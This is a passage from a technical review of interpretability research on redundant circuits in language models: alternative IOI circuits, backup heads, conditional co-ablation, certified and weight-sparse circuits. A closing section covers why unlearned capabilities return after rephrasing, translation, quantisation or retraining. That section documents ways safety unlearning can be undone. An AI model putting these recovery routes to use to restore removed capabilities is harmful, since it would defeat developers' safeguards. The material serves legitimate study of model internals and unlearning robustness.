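The argument has three weaknesses. First, it shows that two circuits agree with each other, but it only assumes that they match the full model. Second, the condition for low overlap is very strict. For circuits of 1,200 connections that overlap by no more than 4.1%, the guarantee covers at most three measured numbers, even if B is no larger than δ. Third, the argument adds up separate effects, an approximation that works best for small changes, but these circuits run with over 95% of the model's connections set to zero. The case for alternative circuits in GPT-2 therefore depends on the search results.

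### What the different circuits have in common

The 4.1% overlap between the two IOI circuits gives every connection equal weight, so it doesn't show whether the shared connections are the important ones. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits reached over 90% accuracy on their own, where guessing between the two names would give 50%. Twenty random selections the size of these circuits would almost certainly have no connection in common, so this shared group is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

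Removing either circuit of the original pair from the full model also reduced accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing. In the toy example with components A and B, by contrast, the network works perfectly without A because B is still there. When the team removed the first IOI circuit, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place, along with most of the rest of the model, but the model still failed at the task. The second circuit is therefore not a working replacement for the first, either because both circuits need some of the 96 connections they share or because the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the second.

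The two circuits also share many components, with an overlap of 64.2%. This is weaker evidence of a common mechanism, because each circuit includes around 70% of all components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

### A circuit with three connections

Starting from the 11 common connections, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. They found one with three connections and an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output.

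Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which normally lowers the logit of the right answer. Its role here probably comes from the ablation. The three-connection circuit leaves out the head's query and key inputs, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. It lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and "John" appears twice while "Mary" appears once, so it suppresses "John" more and leaves "Mary" with the higher logit.

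If this is right, the circuit solves the task by a method that the intact model doesn't use. The test shows that these connections can produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is switched off, but not that they normally do.

The team also removed the same connections from the otherwise intact model:

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
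| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that no single connection is indispensable. But removing two of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections makes it prefer the wrong name more often than the right one. If GPT-2 had several independent circuits for this task, removing so few connections should not have this effect.

The model may also lose much of its margin after one removal, even though its accuracy stays near perfect. The three connections form a chain, so removing any one of them breaks it. The further damage from removing a second must therefore come from something else, such as the connections' effects on other parts of the model.

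The team then repeated the search with all three connections forbidden. They found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full IOI task, but they did find accurate circuits when they split the sentences into two sets by the order of the names. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that even the three connections together are dispensable. However, the right answer is always the first name mentioned in one set and always the second in the other. Each set is therefore an easier task than IOI, because a circuit could score perfectly by picking the name in that position, without detecting that any name occurs twice.

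### How much a circuit has to reproduce

The number of acceptable circuits depends on what researchers require of a circuit. Chen and colleagues showed this with Edge Pruning, another search method. When they required only that the circuit favour the right name, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 6.4%. When they required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 34.0%. For the Python task, it rose from 10.9% to 34.4%.

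They attribute the higher figures to connections that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. Another possibility is that the looser requirement admits circuits that reach the right answer in ways the model does not. The experiment cannot show which of these is right, though Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations for networks that had to compute more functions, which fits the idea that extra requirements rule out alternatives. Even under the stricter requirement, about two thirds of the connections in the least similar pair belonged to only one of the two circuits, so matching the whole output reduces the range of possible circuits but still leaves more than one.

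### Different connections, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reached a more moderate conclusion than Chen and colleagues' paper, which Niu also worked on. The study used a copying task to examine whether circuits with different connections also compute different things. A prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth.

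The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew the words from four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four. Three searches for each of these five conditions in each model gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, most of the apparent difference between the circuits for rare and common words came from the search used to find them. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by 37% on average, and two searches within the same band overlapped by only 38%.

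The team then grouped connections by how many of the five conditions ACDC had selected them in. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the connections selected in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Connections selected in only one condition scored 0% on their own. Adding them to the connections found in all five conditions raised accuracy almost equally for every frequency band, so connections that ACDC had selected only for rare words also helped with common words.

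In a further test, Bayat Makou and colleagues recorded the model's internal state as it processed words from one band, then inserted that state into a second run on words from the same band or a different one. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the bands matched. They conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation and that ACDC picks somewhat arbitrarily among interchangeable connections.

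A method that cannot detect different computations would also give this result. To test for this, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether a model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Six models learned both rules, and separate ablations confirmed that they relied on different components for each. When the method was applied to these models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method can detect different computations, at least when they differ this much.

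The circuits have less in common than the 99% figure suggests. The connections found in *all five* conditions recovered 71% of circuit performance in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The core that works consists of connections found in most of the conditions, so it may include some that individual circuits lack. Bayat Makou and colleagues also varied only the words, so they had little reason to expect more than one mechanism, and they did not push their circuits to differ, as Chen and colleagues had done. Their results show that different connections are poor evidence of different mechanisms, but don't rule out a model having several mechanisms for one task.

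They also found that a lenient test can make a circuit look more complete than it is. Many studies test a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, the core found in all five conditions was 85 percentage points more accurate when tested this way than with only its own connections.

### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

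The interpretability company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from a large model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary and whether other neurons would work equally well. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so one can test them all.

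Yavuz's first experiment shows how zero ablation can wrongly suggest that neurons help a model recall facts. A small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. However, replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, so they could hardly have carried information about a particular city. Zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the rest of the model relied on.

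A similar problem affects Chen and colleagues' circuits, because most of their tests set everything outside the circuit to zero. Some connections may be in those circuits because they supply a constant signal that this ablation removed.

The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to find the main character, Simba, and then the killer, Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer (here, "Simba"). Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

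A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and sometimes two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Among the questions where the whole group could change the answer, Yavuz found such pairs for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

This need not mean that the model has two separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and additive effects alone can produce separate subsets that each change the answer. Suppose there are six neurons, and changing each one lowers the margin by 1. If the original margin is 2.5, changing any three neurons changes the answer, so the six contain two separate groups that work. If the margin is 3.5, it takes four, and any two groups of four share at least two neurons. The neurons are the same in both cases, and only the model's initial confidence differs.

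The data fit this account. Separate subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. The study is also small, with at most 11 questions per model, and covers only subsets of neurons that Yavuz had selected for their effects.

### Removing a circuit and searching again

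A more direct way to look for a second circuit is to delete the first and repeat the search. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for a model's prediction of whether a living agent should come next. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something like a storm. They measured the difference between the average logits of several hundred words for people and a similar number of words for inanimate things.

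They studied GPT-2 Small and three newer models with three to four billion parameters. In each, they found a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. These circuits were large, with up to 13% of the model's connections, but removing just the 20 highest-ranked connections lowered faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06. The most damaging of the other sets of 20 they tried lowered it only to 0.58.

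Punzo and colleagues then removed the whole circuit and searched what was left. The best new circuit in any of the four models had a faithfulness below 0.0005. When they removed only the top 20 connections, which left nearly all of the model in place, the best new circuit reached 0.056. This search should have had a good chance of finding a compact second circuit if one existed.

But the failure could also come from a bottleneck. One of the most important connections in these circuits runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and many later components depend on that layer's output. Several parallel pathways could exist after that layer and all fail when the researchers cut this connection. Punzo and colleagues also note that their method could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

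Their repeated searches agreed much more closely than Chen and colleagues' did, with overlaps of 80% to 100% across different samples of sentences. This is only weak evidence that the circuit is unique. The method keeps the connections with the highest estimated importance and doesn't look for alternatives, so it tends to return the same circuit even if others would work.

### Connections, cores and algorithms

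These experiments show that a behaviour has no single correct circuit. The connections a search finds depend on the search method, the order in which it runs, the sample of prompts and what the circuit has to reproduce. Researchers should treat each result as one sample from a range of acceptable circuits, and run the search several times before deciding which connections matter.

The evidence for a shared core is better. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a core for copying, and another in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement. Chen and colleagues' 11 connections look like a core for the IOI task, and the top 20 connections have a similar role in the animacy circuits. But no study has established a core that stays the same across search methods and kinds of ablation, and the strict core in the Pythia models was less adequate in larger models.

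An explanation could also name an algorithm without specifying exactly which connections carry it out. This kind of explanation suits the Pythia circuits well, because their algorithm stays recognisable while many individual connections vary. Their shared core contains a large share of the heads that carry out a known two-step procedure for copying. Some heads record which token came before each position, and others, called induction heads, use that record to find an earlier match and copy what followed it.

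The algorithm behind a behaviour may not be unique either. Méloux and colleagues matched two different algorithms to the same XOR network with perfect scores, and nobody has shown that Chen and colleagues' alternative IOI circuits all use the same algorithm. If the three-connection circuit works by suppressing the more frequent name, it does the task differently from the name movers. To support a claim about the algorithm, researchers need to test cases where the candidate algorithms would give different answers. A sentence that mentions "Mary" more often than "John", but still calls for "Mary", would distinguish these two.

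Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model. So far, having many circuits has hindered control less than one might expect. Removing any one of the 75 Pythia circuits reduced the model's accuracy on the copying task to at most 0.44%, even though in the larger models the circuits for this task shared well under half of their connections. Removing one circuit disabled the others because it contained enough of what they needed.

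## Can a circuit explanation be made complete despite redundancy?

Researchers can recover some of the redundant parts that a standard search leaves out, but they have no practical way to show that nothing is missing. Their success depends on the kind of redundancy. Duplicates that work at the same time need a different test from a backup that takes over when another part fails.

### Overdetermination and pre-emption

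Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* illustrates the two cases with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would shatter it. If both rocks hit at the same moment, the shattering is *overdetermined* because it has two sufficient causes. If Suzy's rock hits first, her throw *pre-empts* Billy's, which would otherwise have broken the bottle. In both cases, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so a test based only on what happens without her throw would not identify it as a cause.

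Components A and B in the earlier toy example are overdetermined causes, while Mueller classifies the IOI backup heads as a case of pre-emption. Pre-emption is easier to investigate because the researcher may already know which component to remove first. Wang and colleagues could start with the name movers, which they had found despite the backups by measuring only each head's direct effect on the output. Single ablations don't reveal a starting point for A and B, and Mueller concludes that finding causes like these may require searching over sets of components.

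How often overdetermination occurs is less clear. As of Mueller (2024), nobody had shown true overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. Overdetermination could still arise where a component saturates. If either of two neurons alone can push the component close to its maximum, removing one of them changes little.

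The choice of prompts can also make components look redundant. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, and both make the model more likely to output a country's name. They may have almost the same effect on a narrow set of prompts, but their effects would differ on more varied ones.

Mueller argues that the components a circuit misses may not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will keep missing those kinds. This is a reason to doubt that a circuit can miss a few components and still be useful.

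### Removing connections and restoring them

Researchers can find some overdetermined causes by restoring connections as well as removing them. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) work out what each test detects. Both tests use an ordinary prompt and a corrupted one. For the IOI task, the ordinary prompt is the usual sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alice" so that no name occurs twice.

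*Noising* runs the ordinary prompt but replaces the signal on one connection with its value from the corrupted prompt. *Denoising* runs the corrupted prompt but restores one connection's value from the ordinary prompt. The results depend on how the connections into a component combine. They form an AND gate if the component needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and what the paper calls an ADDER gate if their effects sum.

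| Gate | Noising one connection | Denoising one connection |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The whole effect disappears | Nothing changes |
| OR | Nothing changes | The whole effect returns |
| ADDER | Its share disappears | Its share returns |

Most circuit searches rely on noising, so they can miss OR gates. This explains why ACDC returns different circuits when it examines heads in a different order. Noising the first connection it reaches in an OR gate changes nothing, so ACDC discards that connection. The other connection is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients miss both because they don't re-evaluate the second connection after removing the first.

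The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs every AND and ADDER connection, but only one connection from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every OR and ADDER connection, but only one from each AND gate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues run both tests during the search and keep connections that matter in either. This increases the computation by only a constant factor. It also sorts the connections by gate type. Those that only noising detects belong to AND gates, those that only denoising detects belong to OR gates, and those that both detect belong to ADDER gates. The sorting works only if the two searches are equally strict. If the noising search keeps far more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. The team therefore made both searches keep the same number of connections.

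They tried this on GPT-2 Small with ACDC, Edge Pruning and a gradient method. The three tasks were IOI, subject agreement, and completing phrases such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Removing a circuit found with both tests damaged the model more than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, as one would expect if the combined search had recovered paths that the noising-only search missed. The gap was largest for the gradient method.

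The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, using both tests in the search reduced the average disagreement between two runs by about 90 connections for Edge Pruning and about 22 for ACDC. Two circuits of that size can disagree on up to 2,000 connections, so these gains are modest, and OR gates account for only part of the instability that other teams have found.

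In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates connect interchangeable copies. But ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than OR or AND gates did, which supports Mueller's suspicion that causes in language models mostly combine additively.

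Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are no more faithful than ordinary ones, so the benefit is hard to demonstrate outside the completeness tests. Denoising also misses pre-emption. If a backup head writes nothing while the name movers are working, it has no output on the ordinary prompt to restore, so denoising it cannot bring the behaviour back. To find that head, a researcher has to make the name movers fail first.

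### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned this into a systematic search. The researcher starts with a set of components already known to matter, which the paper calls the primary set. For IOI, these are the three name movers. The search then has four steps:

1. Ablate each of the other heads on its own in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the whole primary set. The resulting output becomes the new baseline.
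3. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each of the other heads in turn and measure the change from the new baseline.
4. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the heads by the difference.

For a head u and a primary set S, the score is:

growth(u) = size of u's effect after S is removed − size of u's effect in the intact model

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero because it doesn't change the probabilities. The researcher doesn't need to specify the right answer to calculate this.

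The subtraction distinguishes backup heads, whose effect is small before the removal and large after it, from heads whose effect is large in both conditions and grows little.

To show why scores from the intact model may not be enough, Gong and colleagues construct a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary set is working and 0 when it is ablated, and let b be the activation of a backup, which is 1 until someone ablates it. The support for the right answer is:

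support = q + (1 − q) × b

In the intact model, q is 1, so the term containing b vanishes. Neither ablating the backup nor changing it slightly has any effect. An irrelevant component with the same activation gives identical measurements, so any score based on these measurements ranks the two equally. Removing the primary set makes q 0, and the support then equals b. Ablating the backup now removes all the support, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

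This proof covers only scores that consider one component at a time in the intact model. With q and b limited to 0 and 1, the formula is an OR gate, so a denoising test could also distinguish the two components. Conditional co-ablation has a clearer advantage when the backup is inactive until the failure. The IOI backups fit this case only roughly because they are partly active from the start.

### What the score adds up

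The growth comes from interactions, meaning effects of joint removal that the separate removals don't account for. Let d be the loss caused by removing a component or a group. For two components:

interaction(A, B) = d(A and B) − d(A) − d(B)

effect of B after A is removed = d(A and B) − d(A) = d(B) + interaction(A, B)

In the toy example, removing A or B alone does not change the margin, but removing both lowers it by 4 points. The interaction is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4, so removing B after A lowers the margin by 0 + 4 = 4 points.

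If a third component, C, can also support the behaviour alone, removing any two of the three causes no loss. Every pairwise interaction is then zero, and a test of all pairs would find no redundancy. But removing C after A and B causes a loss of 4. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a component's effect equals the sum of its interactions with the removed set, including those that involve three or more components. The method gives this total without measuring each interaction, but it doesn't identify which combination produced it.

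Searching the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 Small takes 284 passes over the test prompts. The search took six minutes on one GPU for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

### How many backups the search found

Gong and colleagues treated the eight backup name movers documented by Wang and colleagues as the correct answers. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking scores about 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best single-component score from the intact model reached 0.665, and ranking heads only by their effect after the removal, without the subtraction, reached 0.758.

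To test whether the result depended on which heads they removed, the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change to the output. Starting from these control sets, the method scored only 0.40 on average. The result therefore depends on removing the name movers in particular, rather than on damage in general.

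The comparison with intact-model scores makes the advantage look larger than it is. A method that looks for heads active on the same inputs as the name movers scored 0.93 without ablating anything. The proof doesn't rule this out, because that method compares components with one another. But its choices were less convincing when the team later ablated them along with the name movers and compared the result with ablating the documented backups.

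When only eight of 141 heads are correct, a method can also have a high AUC and still rank wrong heads near the top. Average precision, which puts more weight on the top of the list, was 0.557 for conditional co-ablation and 0.098 for the best intact-model score, where 1 is perfect. Some of the highly ranked heads counted as wrong may be real backups that the original study missed. Preventing the method's top eight heads from responding after the removal reduced the margin by 0.90 points, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups.

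### How much of the gap closed

The team then added the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups. They removed the name movers from the full model and from the circuit, and defined incompleteness as the difference between the two drops in margin, which would be 0 for a complete circuit.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit | 0.47 |
| Primary circuit plus random heads | 0.50 |
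| Documented circuit | 0.30 |
| Primary circuit plus heads with the most growth | 0.24 |
| Primary circuit plus heads with the largest effect after removal | 0.18 |

Conditional co-ablation closed about half of the gap, slightly more than the documented circuit did, but the cruder ranking without the subtraction closed even more. Gong and colleagues point out that a method can match on one number for the wrong reasons, and that removing the heads chosen by the cruder method has quite different effects from removing the documented backups.

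Their own match is not as close as they say. The margins after the two removals differed by 0.99 points, in a task where the intact model's margin is 2.57. Random heads gave a difference of 1.24. The match was clearer for the probabilities of all possible next words.

The researchers also tested eight models other than GPT-2, from six architecture families, using induction heads, which copy repeated text. In all eight, adding the heads the method selected gave a more complete circuit than adding random heads. Adding the next-strongest induction heads in the same model is a fairer comparison, and the method did better than that in five of the eight. Across 12 further tests on four mechanisms, the method's scores agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. So beyond its best-studied case, the method does better than chance but is much less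 reliable.

### The need for a starting set

The researcher has to supply the primary set, and the results with the wrong sets show how much the outcome depends on that choice. A partly correct set may also be inadequate. Ahmad and colleagues tested two-neuron cores and found that later components responded more to controlling both neurons than to controlling either one. At low doses, the joint response was larger than the sum of the two separate responses. A researcher who starts with half of the primary set may therefore see less than half of the compensation.

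Without a starting set, researchers would have to remove components in combination, and larger models have far more combinations than GPT-2 Small. Mueller suggests building sets greedily, one component at a time, but a greedy search can fail at the first step if no component has an effect when removed alone.

The researcher can also repeat conditional co-ablation, adding the new backups to the primary set and looking for backups of those. Even if a round finds nothing, the circuit may be incomplete, because several remaining components might each be able to take over alone. Similarly, Punzo and colleagues did not find a second animacy circuit, but they note that a backup might appear only with a different search objective or different sentences.

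### Circuits that survive changes to the data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that changing a few example prompts can change the circuit a search returns. Its method runs an existing search about 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the examples, and counts how often the search selects each component. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if nearly all runs select it, and as outside the circuit if nearly all runs reject it. It makes no decision about the remaining components, but leaves them out of the circuit too.

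The certificate holds for any set of up to r insertions, deletions or replacements of examples, with 99.9% confidence. If p is the probability of deleting each example from a run and τ is the share of votes required, then r is the largest whole number for which:

p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ

Changing r examples can affect a run only if at least one of them is in its subset. All r are absent with probability p^r, so the changes can shift a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p^r. In the team's default setting for image models, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95. One changed example can shift the vote by at most 0.4, so a component with more than 95% of the votes keeps more than 55%. Two changes could shift it by 0.64, so r can be at most 1. Reaching an r of 59 with the same τ requires a deletion rate of about 99%, which leaves each run with roughly one example in a hundred.

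In GPT-2 Small, certification shrank the IOI circuit from 30% of the search space to 12.9% and the circuit for comparing years from 4% to 1%, with 100% accuracy in both cases.

The results for image models look more impressive but are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model identified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. With a gap that large, the circuits aren't reproducing what the model does. A circuit for crocodiles was also tested only on pictures of crocodiles, so one that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%.

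Certification does not solve the problem of redundancy, and may make its effects worse. Suppose A and B are interchangeable, and which one a run picks depends on the examples it receives. Each gets about half the votes, so the certified circuit contains neither. If the search always picks A because it examines A first, the method certifies that A belongs in the circuit and B does not, and the result is stable but incomplete. Anani and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient for the task, not whether they were complete. They warn against treating a certified circuit as a full account of a model's behaviour.

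### Training models to have small circuits

Another option is to train a model to have fewer pathways from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to other parts of the model.

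The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a target with the rest of the model fixed at its average values. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

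The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections in the whole model, nine of which the circuit uses, so few other routes could pass through them.

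Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuits and left the rest of each model intact, which severely impaired performance on the tasks. If a complete and independent second circuit had been available, the models should still have performed well. The impairment is therefore good evidence against large-scale redundancy on these tasks, although a shared bottleneck could produce the same result, as with the animacy circuits.

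The choice of ablation also helped with completeness. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them never disturbs the part of the circuit that copies the name, and a search based on swaps leaves that part out. Replacing activations with their averages over ordinary code does disturb it.

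Some redundancy remained in the circuit that counts nested brackets, where two successive attention layers write nearly the same signal. Gao and colleagues checked that one layer could largely replace the other, then removed the second by hand and scaled up the first to compensate. This makes the circuit easier to read, but the published explanation omits a pathway that the model uses.

The simplified explanation still correctly predicted an error. According to the circuit, the model averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

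### Small circuits that the model may not use

Drori repeated the work on simple English stories in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less so on a third. But the search could also produce circuits for behaviour the model didn't have. Drori searched for a circuit that followed a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", in sentences where the correct next word was "he" or "she". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task.

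In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could pass by choosing the opposite gender to the second person. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that met the target, but many of these circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender. The model gave the right word an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so it must have been choosing the word in some other way.

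Drori set the removed parts to zero rather than to their average values, and suspects that using averages would have given more faithful but larger circuits, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The results therefore count more against the search method than against sparse training. One reply to Drori's post suggests ablating many subsets of the network outside the circuit instead of all of it at once, which would make it harder for a circuit to succeed through one combination of removals that happens to work.

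The main obstacle to using sparse models in practice is the computing power they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding more potential connections while holding the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but they could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

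That was still a challenge a year later, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November. Partial sparsity may reduce the loss of capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a model by Drori that combines a sparse core with a dense output stage and loses less capability than a fully sparse one.

Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the most capable systems, so they propose training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned mappings that translate between the two models' internal states. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They suggest using such pairs to study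 narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, without explaining the whole dense model.

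## Why do capabilities come back after they have been removed?

Developers usually remove a capability from a finished model by training the model a little more rather than by deleting a circuit. The model then stops giving the unwanted answers, but often only temporarily. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies in which models revealed forgotten information when researchers rephrased their questions or translated them into another language. Further training can also bring the information back, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even training on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning. Redundancy is one possible reason, but there are at least four others, and they call for different remedies.

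### How developers unlearn

Developers start from a forget set and a retain set. Ideally, the resulting model would match one trained from scratch without the forget set, but retraining a large model is far too expensive.

Gradient-based methods adjust the weights in small steps to change the outputs. The simplest, gradient difference, combines two errors:

total loss = error on the retain set − w × error on the forget set

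Training reduces the total loss, so the model gets better on the retain set and worse on the forget set. The weight w sets how much forgetting counts toward that loss. The formula doesn't specify when to stop training. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) stop soon after the model does worse on the forget topic than a model that never saw it, because further training mainly damages the model.

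Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model not to produce the texts in the forget set, making smaller updates as those texts become less probable. SimNPO is a simpler version that doesn't need the original model for comparison. Representation misdirection (RMU) shifts the model's internal states, rather than its outputs, towards a random vector whenever it processes text from the forget set.

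Locate-then-edit methods first estimate where the model stores a fact and then change only those weights. ROME, an early example, rewrites one matrix in a single MLP layer, which it treats as a memory linking a subject ("Paris") to a fact about it ("is in France"). Neither family of methods requires finding a circuit first.

### What a relearning test measures

To test whether unlearned facts remain in a model, researchers split the forget set. They make the model unlearn the whole set, retrain it on one part, and test it on the other. Testing it on the same facts used for retraining would show little, since any model can learn facts it is trained on.

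Some studies retrain the model on part of the forget set, the facts it was meant to unlearn, and test it on the rest. Xiao and colleagues retrain on 80% and test on the remaining 20%, while *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) splits the set in half. If the facts are independent, the retraining data contain no information about the tested facts, so any improvement on them must come from something the unlearning left behind.

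Guo and colleagues also give a case where the test is invalid. They edited models to say that every basketball player in their data played golf. Retraining on half of these players teaches a model that people in this group play basketball, so it can answer correctly for the other half without retaining the original facts about them. In another task, retraining restored so little after any edit that the test did not separate good edits from bad ones.

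A relearning test can show that knowledge remained, but a test that recovers nothing doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because longer training or training on different data might still recover it.

### Five explanations for the return

The possible explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Redundant copies | Fully erasing one copy leaves another that can supply the answer |
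| Poor aim | Changing the weights that store the knowledge makes the removal last |
| Suppression | The knowledge is still readable inside the model after the outputs stop showing it |
| Entanglement | Thorough removal damages knowledge the developer wants to keep |
| Related knowledge | The model can infer the fact, or quickly relearn it, from facts it still has |

Several of these can be true at once. An edit with poor aim, for instance, may succeed only by suppressing the output.

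Redundancy does not easily explain why a capability would return only after a delay. The backup heads in the IOI circuit take over within the same run, without any retraining. If an unlearned model had a backup like that for a forgotten fact, it would keep giving the right answer, and the developer would notice immediately. Gradient-based unlearning continues until the answer has largely disappeared from the outputs, so it must have disabled or blocked every route that the forget-set prompts use. A surviving copy can explain a later return only if those prompts don't reach it, or if it needs some training before it works.

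A network could plausibly store separate copies of a capability that serve different prompts. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others. But this could also happen with a single stored copy, if the unlearning blocked access to it from only one language.

The survey also describes evidence that unlearning can suppress knowledge without erasing it. Companies often compress models by quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, and this can bring back unlearned knowledge. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten facts, so the information must still have been in the weights.

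### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

The idea of aiming an edit at the right weights ran into trouble early. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested it on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They used causal tracing, a form of the denoising test. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer knows the answer, then restores the original output of a few neighbouring MLP layers:

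tracing effect = (probability with the layers restored − probability with noise) ÷ (original probability − probability with noise)

The probability here is the probability of the right answer. An effect of 1 means those layers fully restore the answer, which suggests they carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues then used ROME to replace 652 facts with false ones, editing each fact at several different layers. If location mattered, edits should have worked best at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful when they tried to erase facts instead of replacing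 them.

Their explanation was that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override what another layer stores. But their main measure was how far an edit changed the model's output. An edit that overrides a fact would score well even if the original were still intact, so the experiment provides little evidence about which edits last.

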